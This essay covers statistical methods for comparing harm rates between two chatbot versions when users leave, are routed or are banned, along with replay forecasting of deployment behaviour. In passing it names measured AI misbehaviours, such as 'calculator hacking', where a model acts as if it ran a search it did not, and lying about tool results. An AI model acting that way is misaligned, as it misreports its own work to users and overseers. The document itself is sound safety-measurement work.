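Some companies will want to know which users version B protects or endangers. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the effect of a treatment for patients with given recorded traits when dropout is informative. The outcome is the time until an event, which for a chat service could be the number of weeks until a harm.

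At one extreme, every departed user would have met a harm immediately after leaving. At the other, they would have gone on unharmed for the longest plausible average time, γ. For each version and kind of user,

width of the range = share who left unharmed × γ

Analysts can sometimes set γ from medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite lung cancer trials in which patients rarely survived more than two to five months after dropping out. Without such knowledge, analysts have to use the longest possible time.

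No comparable figure seems to exist for chat users. If γ were four weeks in the two-type example, the range for high-exposure users would be 1.1 weeks wide with version A and 3.1 weeks wide with version B, so the range for the difference would be 4.2 weeks wide. These users would average only 6.9 unharmed weeks out of ten if nobody left. For low-exposure users, the range for the difference would be 3.1 weeks wide. The method would be least informative about the people most at risk because version B causes them to leave.

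Wang and colleagues tested their estimator on more than 60 simulated datasets in which 20%, 40% or 60% of patients dropped out. A simpler method, which inserts estimated quantities directly into the formulas, had an average error in estimating the limits 1.43 times as large as their estimator's, and it often gave ranges that were too narrow. These tests show that the estimator can find the right limits for a given γ, but an analyst who chooses too small a γ would still get a misleading range.

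### Link the two times with a copula

A copula is a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen strength of dependence. Analysts often describe the strength of dependence between harm time and departure time with Kendall's τ. For two users picked at random, τ is the chance that the user with the earlier harm time also has the earlier departure time, minus the chance that the user with the later harm time does. A τ of 0 means that neither is more likely, and a τ of 1 means that the two orders always agree.

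One standard choice, the Clayton copula, has the form

Pr(harm time > t and departure time > c) = [S(t)^(−θ) + G(c)^(−θ) − 1]^(−1/θ), with τ = θ / (θ + 2)

S(t) is the chance that a user has not been harmed by time t if nobody leaves, and G(c) is the chance that a user has not left by time c if nobody is harmed. Once the analyst fixes τ, the observed first harms and departures determine both curves. The analyst works forward from the first day and finds the values of S and G that reproduce each new group of events.

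| τ in the two-type example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 16.6% |
| 0.8 | 37.8% | 38.5% |

As with the multiplier, the company has to let τ differ between the two versions. Departures from version A are independent of harm, so its τ is 0, while version B's τ has to be about 0.45 to give the correct 14.9%. An analyst who used the same τ for both would wrongly find version B safer by 5 to 6 points, and the result would look robust because it would hold at 0, 0.1 and 0.5.

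In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, Plečko (2026) used copulas and data on 249,958 intensive-care patients in Australia to compare how soon Indigenous and other patients would need readmission if nobody died first. Plečko assumed that death and readmission were positively dependent, since frailty and severe illness make both more likely, and tried τ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Indigenous patients had a higher burden of readmission, and the gap grew over time. The estimate of the part of the gap not explained by illness or background was too uncertain for firm conclusions.

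Plečko notes that choosing a copula family is also an assumption. Families with the same τ can place the dependence at different times, such as among the earliest or latest leavers. The multiplier is easier to discuss with people who know the product, because they can form a view on whether departed users were twice as likely to be harmed, whereas few people have a view on whether τ is 0.3 or 0.5.

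### Trim the version that keeps more users

In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a different kind of bound, which applies only to users who would stay whichever version they were given. It requires no assumption about how risky the departed users were. It does assume that users were assigned at random and that the version affects departure in only one direction. If version B causes some users to leave, it must not also keep users who would have left version A.

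Under that assumption, everyone who stays with B would also have stayed with A. The users who stay with A include the same kinds of people, plus some extra users whom B would have driven away. The company knows how many extra users there are but not which ones, so it removes that number from A's results in the two most extreme ways, taking out either as many harmed users as possible or as few as possible.

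In the two-type example, 63.6% of version A's users and 53.8% of version B's either stay all ten weeks or are harmed before they leave. The extra users make up (63.6 − 53.8)/63.6, or 15.5%, of A's group. In A's group, 18.9% were harmed. If all the extra users were harmed, the rate among the rest is (18.9 − 15.5)/84.5, or 4.1%. If none were, it is 18.9/84.5, or 22.4%. The rate in B's group is 13.4%, so B's rate minus A's is between −9.0 and +9.3 points. This range is much narrower than Peterson's, but it describes only about 54% of users.

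The limits are uninformative when harms are rare. If fewer users experienced a harm than the company has to trim, the lower limit on version A's harm rate is zero, so the data cannot show that B is safer.

*Good Question!* shows how much a modest difference in attrition can matter. In this field experiment, researchers gave some new questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, one or two anonymous upvotes. Attrition was 32.8% in the control arm and 28.5% in the most heavily treated arm. The researchers used Lee bounds and report that the effects are robust to worst-case selective attrition.

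Their published percentages support that for one upvote but not clearly for two. Within four weeks, 16.3% of control users answered someone else's question, compared with 18.1% of those given two upvotes. Lee's basic method trims 6.0% of the two-upvote arm, which puts the effect between −3.4 and +3.0 points. Attrition with one upvote works out to about 31%, so the method trims about 2% of that arm and puts the effect between roughly +0.6 and +2.8 points. Accounting for sampling error would widen both ranges, while using recorded traits to trim more selectively could narrow them.

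The one-direction assumption is plausible in that experiment, because upvotes attract answers and answered questions are less likely to disappear. It is much less plausible for a new chatbot version that changes tone, refusals and content all at once. A stricter version may lose people whose requests it refuses but keep people whom the old version alarmed. Some ChatGPT users found GPT-5 cold, but others may have stayed because it flattered them less.

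Lee bounds can be narrow and wrong when some users would leave only version A and others would leave only version B. Suppose that each user has the same risk of harm with either version. Of every 100 users, 10 would leave only version B and have a 50% risk, 10 would leave only version A and have no risk, and 80 would stay with either version and have a 10% risk. Each version keeps 90 users, so the method trims no one and the two bounds are equal. Both equal the observed difference, which is 5.6 points in version B's favor (8.9% for version B and 14.4% for version A), although the true difference is zero.

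A company can check for this problem by comparing departures separately among new users, long-standing users, and people who raise risky topics. If version B loses more users than version A in one group and fewer in another, the assumption fails for the arm as a whole. The company can then trim within each group, as long as version B only causes extra departures or only prevents them in that group. Equal departure rates within a group do not prove this, because version B could drive some users away while keeping as many others who would have left under version A.

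## Check the assumptions against live conditions

All the methods so far, even the bounds, start from a table that lists each user's version, first harm and departure date. On a live service, any of these entries can be wrong, and the errors often differ between the two versions.

### When silence counts as leaving

Few users announce that they are leaving, so most companies count a user as gone after a fixed period without activity. *User Engagement in Mobile Health Applications* (2022) describes the trade-off in choosing that period. A longer period makes it more certain that silent users have quit, but it delays the result. A short period counts users who are on holiday as gone, and a first-harm analysis then ignores any harm after they return.

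Suppose that each version has 1,000 users, of whom 100 have a first harm within ten weeks and 300 others leave for good. Version B's users take more breaks. With version A, 60 users return after a break of 1 to 4 weeks, including 8 who are harmed only after returning. Another 15 return after 4 to 8 weeks, including 2 who are harmed only after returning. With version B, 200 users return after the shorter break and 40 after the longer one, including 30 and 10, respectively, who are harmed only after returning.

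| Silence that counts as leaving | Harmed before leaving, A | Harmed before leaving, B | Departures that were only breaks, A | Departures that were only breaks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.0% | 6.0% | 20% | 44% |
| 4 weeks | 9.8% | 9.0% | 5% | 12% |
| 8 weeks | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The versions harm the same number of people, but a one-week cut-off makes version B look a third safer.

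Game companies also have to choose how long a player must be inactive before counting as gone. *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* (2019) uses the shortest period for which fewer than 5% of the players counted as gone later return and those who return account for less than 1% of sales. A few days are enough for casual games, while online role-playing games need longer. A chat company could use a similar rule, with missed harms in place of missed sales, but it would have to check each version separately. In the example, a four-week cut-off just meets the 5% limit for version A and fails it for version B. It misses 2% of version A's harms and 10% of version B's. A company that set the cut-off from old data on version A would not notice that it is too short for version B.

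Some users who go silent are still active under another account or on another device. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Clustering-based Imputation for Dropout Buyers in Large-scale Online Experimentation* that eBay's experiments can lose track of a shopper who moves from the desktop app to the mobile app. Similarly, a chat user who opens a second account after an alarming answer is counted as one departure and one new user, and the new account may get the other version. Assigning versions by login instead of by device solves the problem of users switching devices, but not of users opening second accounts.

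Users can also leave only in part. *ChOracle* (2019) notes that people who use free services may use several competitors at once. Someone might take medical questions to a rival chatbot and keep asking version B for recipes. No inactivity cut-off would detect this, and version B's harm rate would fall. The company can look for partial departures by comparing how the share of messages on risky topics changes in each arm.

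*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* shows how reduced use can contribute to an apparent safety gain. On an Indian video platform, users who got random posts instead of a personalised feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts. They also saw 14% fewer posts overall, so the toxic share of what they saw fell by only about 15%. The users who had previously seen the most toxic posts cut back the most and reported spending more time on other platforms.

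### Users who move between versions

A user assigned to version B may get answers from another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and what the user asked for. Smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit. It also reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with GPT-4o, but it does not explain how those tests counted messages answered by another model.

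In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router for safety as well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could switch models from one message to the next during an emotional conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it sent messages with signs of acute distress to reasoning models at first, and later to GPT-5 Instant. The messages most likely to lead to certain harms were therefore among the most likely to go to a different model.

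Suppose 5% of conversations are sensitive, and version A gives a harmful answer in 4% of these and version B in 2%. Both versions give a harmful answer in 0.1% of all other conversations. A router then sends 80% of the sensitive conversations in each arm to a third model, which gives a harmful answer in 1% of them.

| Conversations with a harmful answer | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
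| Without the router | 0.295% | 0.195% | 0.10 points |
| With the router | 0.175% | 0.155% | 0.02 points |

The smaller difference correctly describes the effect of replacing version A with version B while the router is running, but it would be badly wrong if the company later removed the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI kept its router for Plus and Pro subscribers but removed it for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, who also lost the automatic transfer of conversations that showed distress.

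Dropping the routed conversations and comparing only what each version wrote itself can make one version look safer than it is. For example, a warmer version B might lead people to reveal their distress more openly, so that the router catches 80% of its sensitive conversations and only 50% of version A's. If both versions give harmful answers in 4% of sensitive conversations, the harm rates among the remaining conversations are 0.20% for version A and 0.14% for version B. Version B looks 30% safer because the router removed a larger share of its sensitive conversations.

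Users can also switch on their own. A person who dislikes version B may pick another model from a menu and stay on the service.

The company should count every harm under the version it assigned, whichever model wrote the answer. It should also log which model wrote each answer and why, and compare the switching rates of the two arms. To estimate what the difference would be if no one switched, it can end a user's record at the first switch and give extra weight to similar users who did not switch, much as Robins and Finkelstein did with patients who changed drugs. This fails if the router moves every sensitive conversation, because no similar conversations remain to be weighted. Turning off a safety router for the test would solve the statistical problem but put distressed users at risk.

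### Records that never arrive

Missing records can distort a comparison between two versions. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a Skype test in which a new screen for rating calls seemed to raise the ratings by 8%. A bug had prevented the new screen from sending poor ratings, which created a 13% difference in lost records between the arms. After engineers fixed the bug and repeated the test, the difference in ratings disappeared.

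A chatbot's answers usually come from the company's own servers, so the company is less likely to lose them than Skype was to lose a rating. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings come from the user's app, which may crash or lose its connection before sending them. Privacy settings can also remove whole conversations from the data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied ChatGPT traffic but excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If an alarming answer makes people choose more private settings, a study with these exclusions will miss any later harm to them, even though they still use the service.

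The comparison can be biased even when both arms lose the same share of records. Suppose each arm loses 10% of its records, and 1% of the remaining outputs are harmful in both. If 2% of version A's lost outputs and 6% of version B's were harmful, the true harm rates are 1.1% for A and 1.5% for B. Gupchup and colleagues call this interaction bias and find it harder to detect than the correlation bias that arises when the arms lose different shares.

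Gupchup and colleagues found a possible case in a test of Skype's video software, in which both arms had lost more than 10% of their video records. The time that video spent frozen appeared to change by only −0.03%. They then assumed that the lost calls were poor ones and that the new software had either helped or harmed them. On those assumptions, the change could be anywhere from −2.47% to +2.43%, so they called the test inconclusive.

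Skype used two methods to measure the loss of records from its app. The anchor method matches each app record to a server's record of the same call. In the sequence method, the app numbers its records, and a gap in the numbers indicates a loss. This method detects only gaps between the first and last numbers received, so it misses the loss of a user's final records, which is a serious flaw in a study of departures. Gupchup and colleagues also skipped sequences of fewer than five records, which would exclude many people who quit quickly. A chat company can avoid both problems by matching its harm labels to the server's list of all outputs.

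Gupchup and colleagues judged that most Skype experiments could tolerate losing up to 5% of their records. That limit is too high for rare harms, because if 15 outputs in 100,000 are harmful, a 5% loss would remove 5,000 records, which could include all 15.

### Equal numbers of different users

Most large experimentation teams check that each arm contains the expected number of users. They call a failure a sample ratio mismatch. If the company assigned half of its users to each version, the test statistic is

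χ² = (users in A − users in B)² / (users in A + users in B)

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* sets the threshold for a mismatch at a p-value of 0.0005, which corresponds to a χ² of about 12. For a planned even split, counts of 101,000 and 99,000 give a χ² of 20 and fail. Counts of 1,010 and 990 have the same ratio but give a χ² of 0.2 and pass, because chance easily produces a gap of 20 among 2,000 users. About 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests fail this check.

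Engagement rose when the news site MSN added more cards to an image carousel, but the data initially showed a fall. Some people used the new carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. The increase appeared once those users were restored. A chat company's filter could remove its heaviest users in the same way, including people who spend hours a day with a version that flatters them.

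The result depends on when the company counts users. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an online experiment with 840 participants, each of the five arms started with 165 to 169 people, so a test comparing group sizes at the start would have passed easily. But only 85% of the people in two of the arms finished, compared with 92% in the other three. To detect selective departure, the company should therefore repeat the test each week on the users who are still active.

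It should also test different groups of users separately. Gupchup and colleagues describe a test of the note-taking app OneNote that had no mismatch overall but a 4% mismatch among people opening the app for the first time. The old version did not send records when people gave up on the opening screens.

Even a weekly test misses selective departure when both versions lose the same number of users. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) raises this danger for experiments with online workers. Suppose each version starts with 10,000 users, including 2,000 high-exposure users, and loses 2,000 users in total. The last column of the table gives the share of each group harmed in a typical week before the test, when everyone used version A.

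| Group | High-exposure users | Low-exposure users | Harmed per week before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, stayed | 1,600 | 6,400 | 2.8% |
| Version A, left | 400 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| Version B, stayed | 800 | 7,200 | 1.9% |
| Version B, left | 1,200 | 800 | 6.4% |

Each arm keeps 8,000 users, so χ² is zero. If the versions are equally harmful, version B will still appear about a third safer among those who stay.

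*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2019) recommends using the kind of evidence in the last column. The first test is whether the people who stayed had similar earlier outcomes in both arms, and whether the same is true of the people who left. If so, the comparison is probably sound for the people who stayed. A stricter test requires similar earlier outcomes in all four groups, and passing it supports applying the result to everyone. The example data fail both tests.

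Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 96 field experiments and found that 79% compared attrition rates between arms, while only 61% compared the baseline characteristics of the people who remained. They show that unequal attrition rates do not always cause bias.

A chat company may have too few earlier harms to compare, and new users have no history. It could instead score the risk in each person's first message, which they wrote before either version had replied, and compare the two groups. Similar scores would be reassuring, but the groups could still differ in ways the score does not measure.

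### Users the company removes

Some users leave because the provider bans them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans.

These totals combine several kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not break them down by model version. They still show how quickly enforcement can change. If a company compared one version's harm rate in late 2025 with another's in early 2026, an eightfold rise in bans could lower the later rate by removing people who misused the service.

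When both versions run at the same time, the effect depends on what triggers a ban. Suppose each person makes one dangerous request a week for up to ten weeks, stopping if they are banned. Version A complies with 80% of these requests and version B with 40%. The table shows the average number of harmful answers each person receives.

| What triggers a ban | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with a 40% chance each time | 1.99 | 0.99 |
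| A harmful answer, with a 50% chance each time | 1.99 | 1.79 |

When requests trigger bans, people lose their accounts equally fast with either version, and the comparison correctly shows that version B gives half as many harmful answers. When harmful answers trigger bans, version B's misusers keep their accounts longer because it refuses more often. They have more time to try again, so version B's advantage shrinks to 10%.

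Refusals can also have the opposite effect, since Kireyev found that some people stop after a refusal while others persist. Those who stop may get the same help from a competitor, which matters if the estimand covers harm from any chatbot.

A company should record bans as a separate competing event, note whether the user's request or the model's answer triggered each ban, and apply the same enforcement rules to both arms throughout the test. It should also treat bans separately when it weights the users who stay. Giving extra weight to uncaught misusers who resemble the banned ones would estimate the risk if nobody were banned, which is useful only if the company is considering a change in enforcement.

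### Harm rates that drift

A version's harm rate can change even when the model does not. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They compared how much weekly rates varied within a release with how much rates changed from one release to the next, excluding GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. The variation within a release was larger at the median, but the changes between releases were larger above the 75th percentile.

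Changes in what people asked caused only some of the variation within releases. OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and chance probably contributed too. The sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 15,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week.

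Randomized arms that run over the same weeks share most of this drift, but only if their relative sizes stay the same. Suppose the harm rate under both versions falls from 20 per 100,000 outputs in the first week to 10 in the second. The service produces a million outputs a week, and the company raises version B's share from 10% in the first week to 50% in the second. Over both weeks, version A's rate is 16.4 and version B's is 11.7, so B appears 29% safer. Comparing the versions within each week and averaging the differences removes this error.

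The difference in harm rates between the versions may change over time. Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, estimate a separate effect for each week and test whether the effects are equal. They use whole weeks because people behave differently at weekends. If the effects differ, one possible explanation is that harmed users are leaving. When harms are rare, failing to detect a change is only weak evidence that the difference is stable.

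Departures before a test also affect its results. People who disliked version A have already left, which gives version A an advantage in keeping the rest. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows that a change in the mix of users can reverse a result after launch. In one of Ma's examples, a new algorithm serves a poorly served group better and a well-served group slightly worse. Average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 in the test, but settles at 0.611 as more of the poorly served users stay. Similarly, a version that is safer for vulnerable people could keep more of them and end up with a higher overall harm rate. Reporting results separately for new and long-standing users can reveal part of this effect.

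Users can also influence one another. Colleagues share prompts and conversations, and a prompt that bypasses one version's safeguards may spread to users of the other. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 router continuously on users' behaviour, so people in one arm of a test could affect how the router treated people in the other. This influence usually makes the versions look more alike. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* argues that it mattered little on the platform it studied, partly because the random feed went to only 1% of users and people there rarely followed each other. A company with many workplace or school customers could assign whole organisations to a version, although the test would then need more users.

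### How many harms are enough

For two small harm rates, the number of independent outputs needed in each arm is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (rate A + rate B) / (rate A − rate B)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the rates are equal, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference at 80% if it is real. Distinguishing 10 harms per 100,000 outputs from 15 requires about 784,000 outputs from each version, which would include about 78 harms for one version and 118 for the other. With only 100,000 outputs from each, the company would miss this 50% increase about five times in six.

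Many real rates are in this range. In Williams and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 outputs and helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4. The next table applies the formula to two other changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Outputs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 92,000 |
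| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 million |

OpenAI gave the rarity of undesired responses as one reason for the wide error bars in its GPT-5.1 comparison. Checking many behaviours makes the problem worse. With 20 categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a company should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. If it divides the 5% among the categories, it needs about 1.5 million outputs from each version, instead of 784,000, to detect a difference between 10 and 15 harms per 100,000 outputs.

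The formula also treats harmful outputs as independent, but they cluster within conversations and users. For rare harms, this raises the required number by a factor of roughly

1 + average number of other harmful outputs received by the same user, for each harmful output

If there is one other on average, each arm needs about 1.57 million outputs, or about 31,000 users at 50 outputs each. Williams and colleagues avoided repeats within a conversation by labelling only the last answer in each. They still calculated their error bars as if the labels were independent, so the bars may be slightly too narrow if some users contributed several conversations.

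Departures leave fewer outputs to measure, which makes estimates less precise, but the bias they can cause is often the bigger problem. In simulated experiments with 500 participants, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that losing 30% of the observations for unrelated reasons lowered the chance of detecting an effect from 82% to 74%. A larger sample can make up for that loss, but it cannot correct the bias when people leave because of bad outcomes, which the paper treats as a different and worse problem.

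### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | What breaks it | Likely error | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can see who has left | Long breaks, second accounts, use of rivals | Favours the version whose users take more breaks | Results change with the inactivity cut-off | Try several cut-offs and check returns in each arm |
| Users stay on one version | Routers, model menus, usage limits | Makes the versions look alike; dropping switched messages can favour either | Switching rates differ between arms | Count harms under the assigned version |
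| Records vanish by chance | Bugs, crashes, privacy settings | Favours the version that loses more records of harm | Server outputs have no matching labels | Match labels to the server's full list |
| Equal numbers mean similar users | Different people leave each version | Favours the version that loses riskier users | Earlier harm rates or risk scores differ among those who stay | Compare stayers and leavers in both arms |
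| Leaving is the user's choice | Bans for misuse | Understates the harms of the version whose answers trigger more bans | Ban rates differ between arms | Record bans and their triggers separately |
| Harm rates are stable | New uses, prompt changes, a changing mix of users | Either direction | Weekly rates move in both arms | Compare within weeks and keep the split constant |
| Users do not affect each other | Shared prompts, jointly trained routers | Usually makes the versions look alike | Often none | Assign whole organisations to a version |
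| There are enough harms | Rare harms, repeated harms to the same user | Misses real differences | Wide intervals that allow for repeats | Calculate the sample size before the test |

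## Design the comparison so that less correction is needed

Weights and bounds are meant to correct a comparison after users have left. A company can also choose a design in which departures distort the comparison less. Each design in the table solves one problem that departures cause but leaves another.

| Design | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: both versions answer the same past conversations | The new version changes who is still asking | The conversations come from people who stayed with the old version, and they stop after one new answer |
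| Fixed prompts for every release | The same, for as long as the set lasts | The prompts differ from what users ask |
| First exposures only | Users leave before the company measures them | Harms that take time to appear |
| A random version for each conversation | One arm loses more users than the other | One version's effects carry over into the other's conversations |
| Labelling every output on the server | Leavers never report their harms | Outputs that leavers never received |
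| Following up a sample of leavers | Nobody knows why they left or what happened next | Leavers who don't reply, and outputs they never received |

### Replay past conversations with the new version

In a replay, a company takes conversations that users had with version A, removes A's last answer, and has version B write a new one. OpenAI calls its procedure Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on the same 1.3 million or so ChatGPT conversations in which they tracked drifting harm rates. The procedure has five steps:

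1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep the conversation that led up to each one.
2. Generate the next answer with the new model in a copy of the live system.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions, then count how often an automated grader flags each kind of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to live conversations and compare.

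The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7. The replays' one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where they predicted a fall but the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the replays were right in only 20 of 27 cases when smaller changes were included.

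Forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues expected the GPT-5.4 forecasts to be more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, but their test did not support this. Replay was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less, and a company cannot know in advance which categories will change.

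The forecast was worst for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the copy of the live system is unrealistic (environment error) or because the new version's users bring different conversations (conversation error). Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. For a version B,

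forecast / live rate = (B replayed on A's conversations / B replayed on B's conversations) × (B replayed on B's conversations / B's live rate)

The first factor is the conversation error, because only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the surrounding system differs. Suppose the forecast is 6 per 100,000, the replay on B's own conversations gives 10, and the live rate is 30. The conversation error is a factor of about 1.7 (10/6) and the environment error is a factor of 3 (30/10), so the forecast is 5 times too low. If the two errors go in opposite directions, they can cancel.

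For GPT-5.4, environment error accounted for most of the largest misses. Without it, the largest miss would have been by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves live users, and they have since fixed that difference.

Tools are a more lasting problem because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a grader to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one imitated session. The grader chose the imitated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

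Environment error does less harm when the company replays both versions and compares the two simulated rates. The harassment figures for GPT-5.4 show why:

| Harassment per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 56.0 | 63.4 | +13% |
| Both replayed | 37.6 | 36.5 | −3% |
| GPT-5.2 live, GPT-5.4 replayed | 56.0 | 36.5 | −35% |

The simulation understated both models' rates, so most of that error cancels in the second row. The error would not cancel if it affected only one version, for example because that version has a new behavior involving a tool that the simulation imitates badly.

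OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the comparison this way, replaying GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental-health responses. It used a 10% false-alarm rate for each category without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these two changes could easily be chance. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 users' conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed its pipeline too much to fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against live data, so the accuracy of the changed method's forecasts is largely untested.

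### Whose conversations the company replays

In a replay, version B can't change the mix of conversations, because they took place before B answered anything. If the two versions are equally harmful on every opening, a replay will show no difference on average, whatever the mix. In the two-type example, the live count of harms per active week made version B look 41% safer. A replay would correctly show no difference, even if the company had never recorded exposure.

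However, the openings come only from people who were still using version A. If A had already driven away many high-exposure users, few of their conversations would be left to replay. Suppose A gives a harmful answer in 4% of high-exposure conversations and B in 2%, while in low-exposure conversations the rates are 0.2% for A and 0.3% for B.

| High-exposure share of replayed conversations | Version A | Version B |
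|---|---|---|
| 20%, as when users first signed up | 0.96% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| 2% | 0.28% | 0.33% |

All three rows are correct for the users they describe, but a company that replays only the last row's traffic would reject a version that is a third less harmful to the people who originally signed up.

Williams and colleagues suggest drawing openings from the most recent traffic because rates drift within a deployment. But that traffic contains the fewest people whom version A drove away. A company could replay two samples, one of recent conversations and one of each user's first week, including users who have since left. If B does better on one sample and worse on the other, the choice between versions depends on which users the company expects to serve.

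Replay also misses how people adapt to a new version, because version B writes only one answer and every earlier answer in the conversation is A's. A warmer version might lead someone to confide more over ten turns and then to rely on it, but the replay would stop after B's first answer. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 answers encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000, but the live rate was 32.1. GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 12.6 would have been slightly closer. Adaptation may explain the miss, but so could an unrealistic environment. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

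The 2.5-fold limit on conversation error is less reassuring about departures than it looks, because Williams and colleagues took the live GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after its release, so the sample still included people who gave up on the model after two months.

Besides the privacy exclusions described earlier, Williams and colleagues left out OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, users of the coding product Codex, and companies that reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface. The sample therefore missed many people whose employers require them to use a chatbot, and the risk if nobody left matters most for these people. The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also describe the model without the other safeguards around it, so OpenAI expected users to experience lower rates.

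Replay also cannot measure very rare harms. OpenAI estimates that the limit for its replays is behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, still lists replay among the company's current methods.

### Public conversations and fixed prompts

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. The resulting estimates of live rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower live rate 63.9%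 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) shows where WildChat works badly. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat has the advantage that no current model can cause users to drop out of it. However, its users were volunteers who agreed to publication, and people in distress may have been less willing to take part.

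A fixed prompt set gives every release the same questions, usually difficult ones. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families and collected 82,256 human ratings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful answers to under 3% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 20%, although the paper elsewhere puts the rise at 10%. Departing users cannot explain the rise, because the test involved no users. Harmful answers rose partly because the newer model refused less often, and raters scored refusals as harmless. The two generations also had partly separate rating rounds, with 17 raters in the first and 12 in the second, so a change in the raters' standards could have contributed.

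A fixed set of prompts can be biased against the older version. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer attacks from a fixed set than Astra did. OpenAI expected this because it had generated the attacks to break its earlier models. A fairer set would contain equal numbers of attacks developed against each version.

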